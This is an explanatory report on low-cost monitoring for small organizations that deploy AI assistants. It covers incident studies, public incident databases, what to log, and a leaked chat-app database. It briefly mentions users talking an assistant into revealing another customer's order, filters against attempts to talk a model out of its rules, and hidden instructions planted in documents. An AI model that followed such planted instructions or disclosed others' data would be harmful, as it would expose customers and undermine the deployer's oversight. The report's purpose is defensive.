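# Minimum Viable Post-Deployment Monitoring for Small AI Deployers

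## Small deployers and what monitoring means for them

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system while real people use it, in order to find faults and act on them. Large technology companies have dedicated staff for this work. Many organizations that now run AI products do not, such as a charity with an advice chatbot, a town library with a search assistant, or a software company whose support desk is mostly a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text that writes replies). They either rent a model from another company and build a product around it, or buy a finished product. There are few published answers about which kinds of monitoring these organizations can keep up and which would catch a real failure.

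A *deployer* is an organization that uses an AI system under its own name or authority, usually one built on someone else's model. Legal definitions of the term vary, and legal duties depend on them. The *model provider* is the company that makes or hosts the model and sells access to it. A *small deployer* has no employee whose main job is monitoring, and has at most a few hours of staff time a week for it. Because this definition depends on staff time for monitoring rather than headcount, a firm of two hundred people can be a small deployer.

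### The parts of a small product

A typical product has five parts: an interface, a system prompt, a store of documents, a rented model and some tools. The customer types a question into the interface, usually a chat window on a website. The deployer's software attaches the system prompt, a standing set of instructions about the assistant's role, tone and limits. It then searches the documents, such as help pages or price lists, and adds the passages that best match the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The software sends all of this to the model, which runs on the provider's computers. The model sends back either a reply or a request to use a tool, a function that might look up an order or issue a refund. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it and returns the result, which the model uses to write its reply.

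Who controls each part depends on how the deployer buys. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, assigns responsibility for each kind of text that reaches the model in CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). Two of its purchasing arrangements cover most small deployers:

| Text that reaches the model | Deployer builds on a managed platform | Deployer buys a finished assistant |
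|---|---|---|
| The user's question | Deployer | Deployer |
| System prompt | Deployer | Vendor of the assistant |
| Retrieved documents | Shared | Vendor of the assistant |
| Instructions for calling tools | Supplier of the agent platform | Vendor of the assistant |
| Built-in safety instructions | Model provider | Model provider |

The interface belongs to whoever develops the application, which in the first arrangement is often the deployer itself.

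The row for retrieved documents fits small deployers badly. It lists responsibility on a managed platform as "shared", even though CoSAI's own principle is that every component should have exactly one accountable party, and a stale price list can do a good deal of damage. A firm that buys a finished assistant still writes the help pages the assistant draws on, whatever the vendor's formal responsibility. In practice, the deployer controls its documents under both arrangements but not the model, which it can replace but cannot repair.

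Microsoft advises its cloud customers to start with finished products because they require the least responsibility and expertise. That is sensible for a three-person firm, but CoSAI lists limited visibility into the model's behavior among the risks of using such products. A deployer that cannot see the system prompt will have trouble working out why an answer went wrong.

Finding the cause of a bad answer is hard even for people who can see all the parts of the product. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 practitioners, most of whom build on rented models. Two worked in organizations of fewer than five people and four more in organizations of five to fifty. Twelve began with what they called "vibe checks", informal trials that they judged by feel. Many gathered evidence of bad answers but could not use it to fix the problem,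 because they could not tell whether the prompt, the retrieved documents or the model had caused it. Nineteen interviews cannot show how common this difficulty is, but it arises from the way the product works, because the model receives all its inputs together and returns a single reply.

### Monitoring, testing, filters and observability

The United States' National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines monitoring broadly, as any type of measurement, continuous or not, taken once a system is in at least partial working operation (Rao, Keller and colleagues, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026). *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, adds that the data should help people observe the system's health, detect faults and reduce the harm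 in time. A small deployer that keeps records nobody opens would meet the NIST definition but not the second one.

Ordinary software monitoring tracks whether a service responds, how quickly, and with how many errors. A language-model product can pass all those checks while giving customers wrong answers, so Naveed and colleagues want monitoring to cover output quality as well. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) estimates, without giving figures, that few organizations have a reliable way to judge output quality in live use beyond error rates and response times.

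In evaluation before release, the tester chooses the questions, whereas monitoring covers what the public asks after launch, including things the tester never considered. Rao and colleagues add that a model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions, so passing a test before launch does not guarantee what customers will see. The two activities still overlap. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) treats monitoring as an extension of testing into live use, and the same saved list of questions can be used for both.

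A filter inspects a single message and either allows or blocks it. Microsoft describes safety systems that screen for harmful instructions going into a model and harmful content coming out. In the November 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages (define, observe, detect, notify, analyze, respond) and place such guardrails in the last. A filter can therefore be part of monitoring, but it is a poor substitute for it. It blocks the categories its makers chose, such as hateful text or attempts to talk the model out of its rules, so it lets through a polite reply that gives the wrong refund deadline. The filter's own mistakes also go unnoticed until someone reviews what it blocked.

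*Observability* is the term most easily confused with monitoring, partly because vendors sell the two together. It refers to tooling that makes a system's inner state visible. DORA's *Monitoring and observability*, a guide from Google's research program on software delivery, says that monitoring gathers predefined measurements or logs, while observability lets engineers explore patterns that nobody defined beforehand. O'Reilly's *What Is Observability?* defines the term more strictly, as a measure of how well engineers can explain any state a system gets into, "no matter how novel or bizarre", and says that many software organizations would struggle to meet its criteria. A deployer that rents its model cannot meet that standard. If it builds its own product, it can record the prompt, the retrieved passages, the tool calls and the reply, but it cannot see what happened inside the model between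 them. A small deployer needs only enough of a record to reconstruct one bad conversation.

### What NIST AI 800-4 found

Small deployers can look to the NIST report for guidance. To prepare it, a team from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The team also reviewed 87 papers, then sorted excerpts from the papers and statements from the workshops by theme, which produced six categories of monitoring. The questions below follow NIST's *New Report*, its own summary, and the last column applies them to a customer-support assistant.

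| Category | Question | For a support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Does it still give the correct refund period? |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Does it reply, and how quickly? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Do customers know it is software, and do they leave with a usable answer? |
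| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Can a stranger talk it into revealing someone else's order? |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant rules? | Does it handle personal data as the law requires? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | One small firm can measure very little of this |

The main finding for small deployers is that practitioners lack guidance and resources for monitoring. Workshop participants said they lacked trusted guidelines and standards, and one said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others did not know what to do after finding an anomaly, or whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools. Participants also named cost as a barrier, especially where a person has to review the system's work, and one said monitoring needs to be "cheap enough to be practical". They found it difficult to hire qualified people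 or train existing staff, and one warned that an organization without enough expertise risks "blind spots and overconfidence".

These are experts' statements recorded in the hosts' notes, so they show that the complaints exist but do not measure them. They may also understate the problem for small organizations. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 attendees identified as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distribution platforms, with some overlap. NIST counted attendees by role, not by the size of their employer. If a group like that finds monitoring expensive, a three-person company probably will too.

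The review by Naveed and colleagues supports the point about staff more strongly than the other two. Thirty of its 94 sources report organizational and skill gaps, while nine report missing standards and eight report the cost of monitoring. The review also suggests why trust is scarce. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation and only nine report testing in live production. Only one evaluation involved fewer than ten users or practitioners, so a small deployer choosing a tool will find almost no evidence from a setting like its own.

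NIST AI 800-4 does not fill that gap and was not meant to. NIST describes the report's primary contribution as identifying, organizing and documenting the challenges. The report prescribes no minimum, and its open questions include how often to monitor, who should do it, and whether the effort should vary with risk.

### The example firm

Some arithmetic shows why guidance for large companies does not simply scale down. The *example firm* is an invented company with three people and two hours a week for monitoring. Its support assistant runs on a rented model and handles 500 conversations a day.

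Five hundred conversations a day is 3,500 a week, so two hours of review leaves about two seconds for each. If a careful reading takes two minutes, reading everything would take almost 117 hours a week, or three full-time jobs, and the company only has three people. In two hours it can read 60 conversations, or 1.7 percent. Two hours is also just over 1 percent of the 168 hours in a week, so nobody is watching the assistant for almost all the time it is running.

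If the example firm followed the CoSAI implementation playbook, it would have between eight and nine hours to spend on the first phase, which lasts 30 days. In that phase, CoSAI asks for an inventory of AI systems, a map of vendors, an analysis of gaps in controls, reviews of past incidents and contracts, and a customized framework. The next phase begins with a governance committee that has six roles, but the firm has only three people. Twelve months of operational maturity follow, with quarterly alignment sessions.

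DORA's advice has the same problem. It warns against leaving monitoring to a single person, recommends several routes by which alerts can reach the engineers on call, and suggests checking whether teams in different locations share the alerts fairly. The warning is sound and applies even more to a tiny company, where one illness can stop all monitoring, but a company that small can't solve the problem by adding engineers.

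Fixed costs make monitoring harder for small deployers. A committee meeting takes as long at 500 conversations a day as at five million, but a large company spreads the expense over far more customers. Large companies have not finished working out a method either. van der Maden and colleagues cite an earlier study of teams at Microsoft in which only 36.3 percent had proper evaluation mechanisms and manual testing took up 76.6 percent of the effort.

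Small size does make it easier to assign responsibility. CoSAI describes incidents that stall while the model provider, the cloud platform and the application team blame each other. In the example firm, the person who wrote the system prompt may also maintain the help pages and answer complaints, so the firm can quickly name one accountable person, which is the core of CoSAI's framework.

### What "minimum viable" means

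*Minimum viable* monitoring is the smallest set of practices in which removing any one would let a serious, foreseeable failure go unnoticed or unstopped. If nobody can name such a failure for a practice, that practice is not part of the minimum. A weekly chart of conversation counts may well fail this test. A way to switch the assistant off outside office hours passes, because without it the firm could know that the assistant was giving out customers' addresses but be unable to stop it.

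Applying the test to each practice separately can lead a firm to drop too much. Suppose customer complaints and a weekly reading of conversations would both reveal a wrong refund period. Each looks dispensable because the other would still catch the error, but a firm that dropped both would miss it. The firm has to remove one practice at a time and then test the rest again. The order of removal can affect which practices remain, and with two hours a week it makes sense to try dropping the most time-consuming practice first. Detection speed also matters. If complaints take a month to arrive and the error does serious harm within days, they can't replace the weekly reading.

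"Serious" makes the minimum depend on the product. A practitioner interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues said that evaluation "has to be proportional to what is at stake". A wrong answer about medication can do more harm than a wrong answer about opening hours. "Foreseeable" covers failures that have already happened to someone else or that follow plainly from how the product works. CoSAI describes an airline that had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted the airline's bereavement policy. Any firm whose assistant answers questions about refunds can foresee a similar failure.

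The definition deliberately leaves some problems out, so a firm that does only the minimum may miss a slow change in tone, an attack that nobody has seen before, and nearly everything in NIST's sixth category. The definition also relies on someone's judgment of what is foreseeable, which is difficult for small deployers because they lack expertise. The cheapest substitute for that expertise is published records of other organizations' failures.

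## What counts as a failure and who notices it first

An *incident* is an event in which a deployed AI system caused harm or loss, or nearly did. If an assistant drafts a refund of $4,000 instead of $40 and a clerk stops it, that is an incident even though nobody lost money. A few companies have let researchers study their internal incident files, and several public databases collect cases, mostly from the news. Both kinds of record leave out a lot, and what they leave out depends largely on who noticed the failure.

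### Six kinds of failure

A firm with two hours a week for monitoring can usefully sort failures by how they appear, because that determines who or what can notice them. Rao and colleagues instead use six categories of what to measure, so a wrong answer about a customer's data could fall under functionality, human factors or compliance. The first signs in this table are based on how such products work.

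| Failure | Example | Likely first sign |
|---|---|---|
| Outage or error | The provider's service goes down and customers see an error message | Failed requests |
| Silent failure | The assistant promises a refund within 60 days when the policy allows 30 | A complaint, or a member of staff reading the conversation |
| Misuse by a user | Someone gets a homework helper to write threatening messages | A complaint from the person threatened |
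| Theft of access | A stranger copies the secret key that the firm uses to call the model, and runs other work on its account | A jump in usage, or the bill |
| Data exposure | Anyone with the right link can open a folder of past conversations | A message from an outsider |
| Harmful action by a tool | The assistant cancels the wrong customer's order | A call from that customer |

Of the six failures, only an outage reliably raises the error rate. A *silent failure* is a wrong or harmful output that produces no technical error, so the software appears to be working normally. A tool that cancels the wrong order reports success because it carried out the model's instruction. A thief with a working key sends valid requests and gets valid replies, but software can still count the extra usage on the firm's account. A wrong refund period is harder to detect because it changes only the text of the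 reply.

One event can be two types of failure. If a customer talks the assistant into showing someone else's order, that is both misuse and data exposure, and the person harmed was not in the conversation and may never hear of it. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, examined 499 published incidents and found that most harmed people or groups who had not used the system, so a feedback button in the chat window would not reach them.

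### Who detects failures at a large provider

Microsoft rents out OpenAI's GPT models as a cloud service, and its engineers keep a ticket for every incident. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) draws on hundreds of thousands of these tickets from June 2020 to February 2024, and an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services. The tickets show whether a person or an automatic monitor reported the problem.

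| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people detected | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents that monitors detected | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to fix, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

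"People" here means both engineers and customers, and the study does not separate them, so it does not show how much to rely on customers.

Chen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to how new the services were, with 45.9 percent still in development or preview. Microsoft had also adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of cloud service, so they fit the new product poorly. But the study also notes that users often report invalid outputs, which suggests that the kind of failure also contributes to the gap. If wrong answers are hard for software to recognize, part of the gap will remain even after the services mature.

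*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a later study of incidents at Microsoft, reports that automatic systems detected about 74 percent of 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025. About 74 percent of the incidents also involved the same general server error, which automatic systems detect well. The study covers the layer that runs the models, where most failures are crashes, delays and timeouts, so it does not show that monitors had become better at spotting wrong answers.

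Chen and colleagues read a smaller set of high-severity tickets with detailed explanations to find out what had gone wrong and how engineers fixed it. The main symptom was slow or unavailable service in 49.8 percent of these tickets and failed deployment in 35.7 percent. The remaining 14.5 percent were silent failures on the provider's side, in which the service ran normally but returned invalid outputs. These outputs comprised low-quality replies (10.7 percent of the tickets read) and faults in content filters (3.8 percent), which either let harmful text through or blocked acceptable text. Some silent failures had physical causes, such as faulty graphics chips that could make a model produce gibberish. A deployer can therefore start giving customers bad answers without having changed anything.

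The causes were spread widely:

- infrastructure: 27.2 percent
- configuration: 24.5 percent
- bugs in code: 21.5 percent
- customers' own use of the service: 14.1 percent
- operators' mistakes: 12.7 percent

Engineers improvised a fix in 22.4 percent of cases, and 19.7 percent of incidents cleared up by themselves. Rollback, returning a system to an earlier version known to work, fixed 15.2 percent (8.9 percent through earlier software and 6.3 percent through earlier settings). Engineers rewrote code in only 7.6 percent, because that takes longer. The rollback figure is not a success rate, because it is a share of all the incidents studied, including hardware failures and others that no earlier version could have fixed. The study does not report how often engineers tried a rollback that failed.

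These figures come from one very large provider, and the data end in February 2024. Microsoft's policy kept exact counts out of the paper, so readers cannot tell how many tickets each percentage represents. The tickets also cover only the platform, not the products other firms build on it. If a shop's assistant quotes last year's price from an outdated help page, Microsoft has no incident to record, because its model worked as intended. The share of silent failures in a small deployer's product could therefore be well above 14.5 percent, but the study did not measure it.

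Microsoft's monitors also depend on Microsoft's high volume of traffic. Chen and colleagues describe one that opens a serious incident when more than 4 percent of calls fail within an hour. The example firm has 500 conversations a day, or about 21 an hour if they arrive evenly, so a single failed conversation would be 4.8 percent and would set off the alarm. Ranganathan and colleagues met the opposite problem and list late detection on services with little traffic among their failure types.

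### Silent failures in a one-person operation

Chen and colleagues do not say what share of the invalid outputs people detected. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) reports the share of silent failures that people detected in a system much closer in size to a small deployer's. Wu, an independent researcher, runs a personal assistant that carries out about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to a messaging app. Claude, Anthropic's model, helps with the engineering. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system was failing while every automatic indicator showed it as healthy.

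A person reading the assistant's output caught about 70 percent of the failures. The first sign was typically a summary that looked shallow or had not arrived. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks, and most kept passing throughout. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days before anyone understood what was wrong, and detection usually took ten to a hundred times as long as repair.

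These failures can be hard to see because a system can turn an internal error into a believable false statement, which Wu calls "fail-plausible" behavior. In one incident, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and a bug in the logging code put the error messages into the material that a model was about to summarize. The model treated them as news and wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same thing could happen to a support assistant if its document search returned an error message instead of a help page.

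Wu's figures need some discounting. The collection includes only failures that the automatic checks missed, so tests were bound to catch almost none of them, as Wu acknowledges. It also omits any failure that nobody had noticed by the end of the study. Wu and Claude classified the incidents without an independent check, and Wu may be an unusually attentive reader.

A more important difference for a support assistant is that Wu was both the builder and the reader, and knew what each summary should contain. A customer who asks about the refund period usually doesn't know it, so a wrong answer looks as good as a right one until the refund fails to arrive. The 70 percent figure is therefore better evidence for having staff read some of the output than for waiting until customers complain.

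Wu argues that every incident report should record how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. Large analyses published in 2026 generally lack this information. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children but does not code how each one came to be reported. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) covers 1,901 incidents and codes the type of risk, the AI system involved, the level of impact and the organizations responsible, but not who noticed the failure.

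### What developers watch

Developers who build on other people's models tend to check them more before launch than after. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 such developers, surveyed another 86 practitioners and compared their concerns with 874 entries from the public AI Incident Database. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees described testing for failures, nine collected user feedback, and seven monitored the model's inputs and outputs.

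Some of the others may have monitored their systems without mentioning it. The survey doesn't show whether they did, because it covered only practices that at least half of the interviewees had raised, and slightly fewer than half had raised monitoring inputs and outputs. It did cover collecting user feedback, which had the lowest frequency score of all the practices, at 2.86 on a four-point scale, and 12.8 percent of respondents said they never collected it.

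Lack of tools and staff explains part of this. In the survey, 85 percent agreed that the lack of monitoring systems was a challenge, and 83 percent said the same of staff shortages. One interviewee wanted a dashboard that would reveal failures before users did. Another admitted to dealing with visible problems and not unexpected ones. Many of these developers download models and retrain them, which takes more skill than renting them, so a typical small deployer probably monitors less than they do.

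Gao and colleagues then labeled each database entry with the kinds of failure it involved. An entry could have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

| Kind of failure | Entries | Share of 874 |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable behavior | 440 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 283 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 270 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 242 | 27.7% |
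| Faults in the data used to adapt a model | 66 | 7.6% |
| Poor management of stored data | 27 | 3.1% |
| Data leaks and privacy breaches from the model | 18 | 2.1% |
| Faults in the data used to build the original model | 4 | 0.5% |

The developers worried least about irresponsible use, which accounts for almost a third of the entries, and a great deal about leaks, which account for about 2 percent. But the entries include systems that have little in common with a support assistant, such as driverless cars that ran red lights, and about 43 percent concern systems that process images. The mismatch therefore doesn't show that the developers have the wrong priorities.

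A different sample produces a completely different ranking. In the 499 generative AI incidents that Li and colleagues studied, malicious use appears 198 times, often involving faked images, voices or video, while false statements presented as fact appear 56 times. Few of those fakes came from products like customer support. Among people who had used the systems themselves, false statements were the most frequent source of harm, which is closer to the example firm's situation.

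### How public databases collect cases

Many of the figures people quote about AI incidents come from three public sources. One of them, the AI Incident Database, relies on volunteers, who mostly send in news articles, and on human editors, who decide what qualifies. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 5,866 submissions and 1,460 incidents. 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of the submissions, and most say they come across an article and pass it on.

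The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a more automated monitor. It takes groups of articles about the same event from a news service, and a language model classifies each group as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to an incident) or unrelated news. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in it. The software processes news in four-day windows, so an article that appears a week after the first report can become a second incident. This double counting explains some of the difference in size between the two collections.

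The AI Incident Tracker from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) classifies entries from the AI Incident Database by risk and severity of harm, according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026). It does not look for cases of its own. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives its count for March 2026 as 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents, or roughly four reports per incident. An incident that appears in both the tracker and the database is one piece of evidence.

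Mengesha and colleagues describe six conditions that an incident must meet to enter a database:

1. The harm is detectable.
2. Someone recognizes it as an AI failure.
3. A record of it exists and survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
6. The report fits the database's definition.

Losses compound from stage to stage. If half of the remaining incidents passed each stage, only one in 64 would reach the database. The real proportions are unknown, and they certainly differ by type of incident. The incidents most likely to get through are dramatic events with an obvious AI cause and an English-speaking victim who can attract attention.

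Small deployers do badly on nearly every condition. When the example firm's assistant gives a customer the wrong refund period, the customer may blame the firm's policy, argue with staff and shop elsewhere, without anyone identifying an AI failure or recording it. The same mistake by an airline makes the news, but a journalist who heard about this one would have little reason to write about a three-person company.

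Near misses go unrecorded for a different reason. The AI Incident Database accepts them, and the OECD monitor has a separate category for hazards, but a clerk who stops a $4,000 refund doesn't make the news. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. This is a loss for small deployers, because a near miss shows a weakness before it causes harm.

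Data leaks are scarce in the database because, as Gao and colleagues explain, it records failures as users see them. A person whose conversation has leaked may see no sign of it, and the firm responsible has little incentive to disclose it. Even a public leak can fail the second condition, because if a chat app leaves its users' conversations open on the internet, a reporter may well describe that as an ordinary security breach. The 2.1 percent in Gao's table is therefore very weak evidence of how often AI products expose data.

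Trends in the counts are also unreliable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that public interest in AI brings more reports to the AI Incident Database, while familiarity makes each new failure less newsworthy. It suggests that under-reporting is probably by far the larger effect. Rao and colleagues list the lack of shared information about incidents among the obstacles to every kind of monitoring.

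The incidents that do reach databases are recorded with little technical detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the databases mostly hold high-level information, which is enough to sort cases into broad classes. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* adds that companies rarely publish their engineering fixes or changes to monitoring. A small deployer can learn from a database that an assistant invented a policy, but probably not which check would have caught it.

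The databases are still worth an hour of a small deployer's time. A single well-documented case is enough to make a failure foreseeable, which makes checking for it a candidate for the minimum set of practices. The absence of a case does not prove that a failure won't happen, and a firm should not use the percentages to decide how to divide its two hours.

### Whether automatic monitoring is useless

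Automatic monitoring would be useless only if people found most failures, monitors found little that people would miss, and it made no difference which of them found a failure first. Someone might cite the figures from Microsoft and Wu to support the first of these, but the conclusion depends on all three. If all three held, a firm with little time could skip the technical work and wait for complaints.

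People found a minority of the failures at Microsoft, opening 38.3 percent of the generative AI tickets, or about 39 percent after excluding false alarms from both people and automatic tools. These figures leave out some faults that Microsoft's tools fix before customers notice them. People found most of Wu's incidents, but that collection excludes everything the automatic checks had caught. News-based databases cannot show how often people notice failures first, because they contain only cases that somebody noticed. Sidhu and colleagues cite the 38.3 percent as a sign of gaps in automatic coverage and conclude that automatic detection is necessary but insufficient.

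The claim that monitors find little that people would miss depends on how many people are looking. Microsoft has engineers on call, but the example firm has nobody watching most of the time. If the assistant stops replying late on a Friday, the only people likely to notice before Monday are customers, and some of them will leave. Nobody may see a stolen key being used, because the thief's requests never pass through the firm's chat window. A simple count of spending can reveal the theft the same day, while a person would have to wait for the bill.

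Chen and colleagues found that engineers at Microsoft fixed incidents faster when a monitor reported them than when a person did. One reason is that a monitor's report often links to a troubleshooting guide and includes diagnostic details. In one case, those details immediately showed that an application's secret keys had expired. Monitors' reports were also more likely to go to the right team first, at 90.7 percent compared with 85.7 percent of people's reports.

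This comparison does not prove that monitors cause faster repairs, because engineers build monitors for faults they already understand, and those are probably easier to fix than the unusual ones customers report. A company with three people gains nothing from the routing advantage, but it can easily copy the guide by writing down what to do when a particular alarm goes off.

Automatic checks also work well against failures that have already happened once. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would have fully caught none of them and given partial warning of two. The checks Wu added afterwards could largely block a repeat in 13 of the 15 cases. A person has to discover a new kind of failure, but software can then check for it at all hours, which no one at the example firm can do.

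False alarms are the best remaining objection, since each one takes time a small deployer can hardly spare. Even at Microsoft's higher false-alarm rate of 11 percent, about nine in ten of the monitors' reports were genuine. That figure does not carry over to a small firm, whose rate will depend on its thresholds and traffic volume.

The argument does hold against monitoring that covers only error rates and response times, since neither shows whether the answers are correct. The example firm should therefore have software track errors, usage and spending, and use most of the two hours to read what the assistant told people.

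## What to log, how long to keep it and the risk of holding it

A *log* is the stored record of what went into the system, what came out and which version produced it. It should let someone work out, weeks later, what the assistant told a particular customer and why. With a rented model, the deployer can explain an answer only by what the model received.

### Logs, audit trails and usage statistics

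Usage statistics are counts and averages, such as 500 conversations yesterday at an average cost of two cents. A firm can calculate them from a log. They can show that something has changed, but the firm cannot recover individual replies from them.

An *audit trail* is a record built to prove accountability to others. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes it as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical changes to the people who approved them. In one of the paper's scenarios, a bank's assistant steers a customer towards a mortgage that its underwriters later find unsuitable. The bank needs to know which model, prompt and settings were live that day, which a good log would show. It also needs to know who approved them and whether anyone changed them in an emergency, and a log of conversations would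 not include that information.

Ojewale and colleagues use hashes to reveal tampering. A hash is a short code that software computes from a text, and it changes if the text changes. Each entry in the trail includes the hash of the entry before it, so if anyone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

The example firm has little use for tamper evidence. Its three people need a dated list of changes to the prompt and the help pages, with a name and a reason beside each, which ordinary version-control software keeps as they work. Tamper evidence is worthwhile when a regulator, a court or a large customer has to trust the record. It also makes deletion awkward, because removing an old conversation breaks the chain just as tampering would. A firm can avoid this by putting only hashes and redacted summaries in the trail, as Ojewale and colleagues suggest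 for privacy and scale, and keeping the full text in a more restricted store.

### The minimum record

The log needs one entry for each reply the assistant gives. This invented entry comes from the example firm, whose policy allows refunds within 30 days.

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 September 2026, 10:42 | Matching the reply to a complaint or a change |
| Conversation identifier | c-48213 | Putting the messages of one conversation together |
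| Pseudonymous user identifier | u-7f3a | Finding the same customer's other conversations |
| Model name and version | rented-model, August 2026 version | Telling whether the model had changed |
| Prompt version | support-31 | Finding the instructions in force |
| User's question | "How long do I have to return a kettle?" | Judging whether the reply fits |
| Retrieved document identifiers | returns-summer, version 2 | Finding what the model had read |
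| Tool calls with arguments | Look up order 5521; result: delivered 12 September | Seeing what the assistant did or tried to do |
| Output | "You can return it within 60 days for a full refund." | Establishing what the customer read |
| Filter decisions | Question allowed, reply allowed | Finding wrongly blocked or wrongly passed messages |
| Cost | $0.004 | Spotting runaway or stolen usage |

A pseudonymous identifier is a code that stands for a customer. The deployer keeps the list that matches codes to names separate from the log. The log is still not anonymous, because anyone who has both the log and the list can identify every customer in it.

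Several of these fields are useful only if the firm also keeps the material they refer to. If the log records prompt version 31, someone must have saved the text of that version. Help pages cause more trouble because staff tend to edit them in place, so the log may point to a page that no longer contains what the model read. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, recommend recording a hash of each retrieved passage as well as its identifier. They want to detect tampering by attackers, but the hash would also reveal an innocent edit. The firm still needs to keep the old version of the page to see what it contained.

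The log should record the model version that the provider reports with each reply, if it reports one, because a provider may start using the same product name for a newer model. The firm can leave out the full text sent to the model each time, since most of it is the same prompt and help pages, which the firm can look up by their version numbers. The log should never contain passwords, secret keys or payment details.

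A firm that buys a ready-made assistant will not see all these fields. Before signing, it can ask whether the vendor exports conversations with the time, the sources used and a version number, and who can set the deletion date. With only the questions and replies, the firm could still establish what a customer read, but not why the assistant gave that reply.

### Tracing a complaint

On 2 November, 49 days after the conversation, the customer sends back the kettle and the firm refuses a refund. The customer complains that the assistant promised 60 days. An employee looks up the customer's code in the log and sees that the customer is right.

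The cause takes a little longer to find. The retrieved page, "returns-summer", offers a 60-day refund period under a promotion that ended on 31 August. Prompt version 31 does not mention refund periods, and the order lookup returned the correct delivery date. The model repeated the out-of-date page accurately, so changing the prompt or the model would not have fixed the error. Many of the practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had trouble finding the cause of errors.

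The firm removes the page and then has to find out who else received the same promise. It has had about 31,500 conversations since 1 September. Suppose a search for the page's identifier finds 140. Reading those at two minutes each takes four hours and 40 minutes, which is more than the firm spends on monitoring in two weeks, but still possible. Searching the replies for "60 days" would be quicker, but would miss any reply that used "two months" instead.

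The log would be less conclusive if the page had been correct. The firm could check whether similar questions got a different answer before the latest change of prompt or model. A difference would suggest that the change was the cause but would not prove it. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in audit trails, which show the order of events but not their causes.

### Whether to keep everything

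The case for logging everything and keeping it indefinitely is that storage is cheap, nobody knows what questions will come up later, and a firm cannot go back and record what it missed.

The claim about storage is true. If a conversation takes up 20 kilobytes, the example firm produces 10 megabytes a day, or less than four gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

The claim about future questions is also true, but it only partly supports keeping the text of conversations. Many questions that come up late concern versions, documents, tools or costs, and a firm can answer these without the text. The text also becomes less useful with age, as customers with complaints come forward and the firm rewrites its help pages. At 60 conversations a week, the example firm reads about 3,100 a year and stores 182,500, so it has little time to go back to old ones.

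Zhang and colleagues propose a more demanding form of broad logging. They list 14 categories of threat, from hidden instructions in documents to theft of the model, and the signals to record for each, including the raw text of prompts, counts of invisible characters and measures of how unusual a question is. They want to detect and investigate attacks, and they model their approach on the specialist teams that watch company computers for intruders. A three-person company has no such team to examine the signals, so recording them would not be enough to detect an attack.

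Keeping conversations also creates a risk beyond the expense of storage, because people tell chatbots a lot and one mistake can expose everything a firm holds. The conclusion holds only if that risk is ignored. Protecting the model does not protect a database of old conversations. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, treat logs as a separate place from which private data can leak, with defenses of their own.

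### The Chat & Ask AI exposure

Chat & Ask AI, a phone app made by the Turkish company Codeway, is a "wrapper" that passes its users' messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, much as a small deployer's product does. Codeway claims more than 50 million users, but a firm of any size can make the same mistake.

An independent security researcher named Harry found that outsiders could read the app's stored conversations. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, Harry had access to about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users and examined a sample of a million. The records included each user's complete chat history, with times, settings and the model used. Some users had asked about suicide or how to make illegal drugs.

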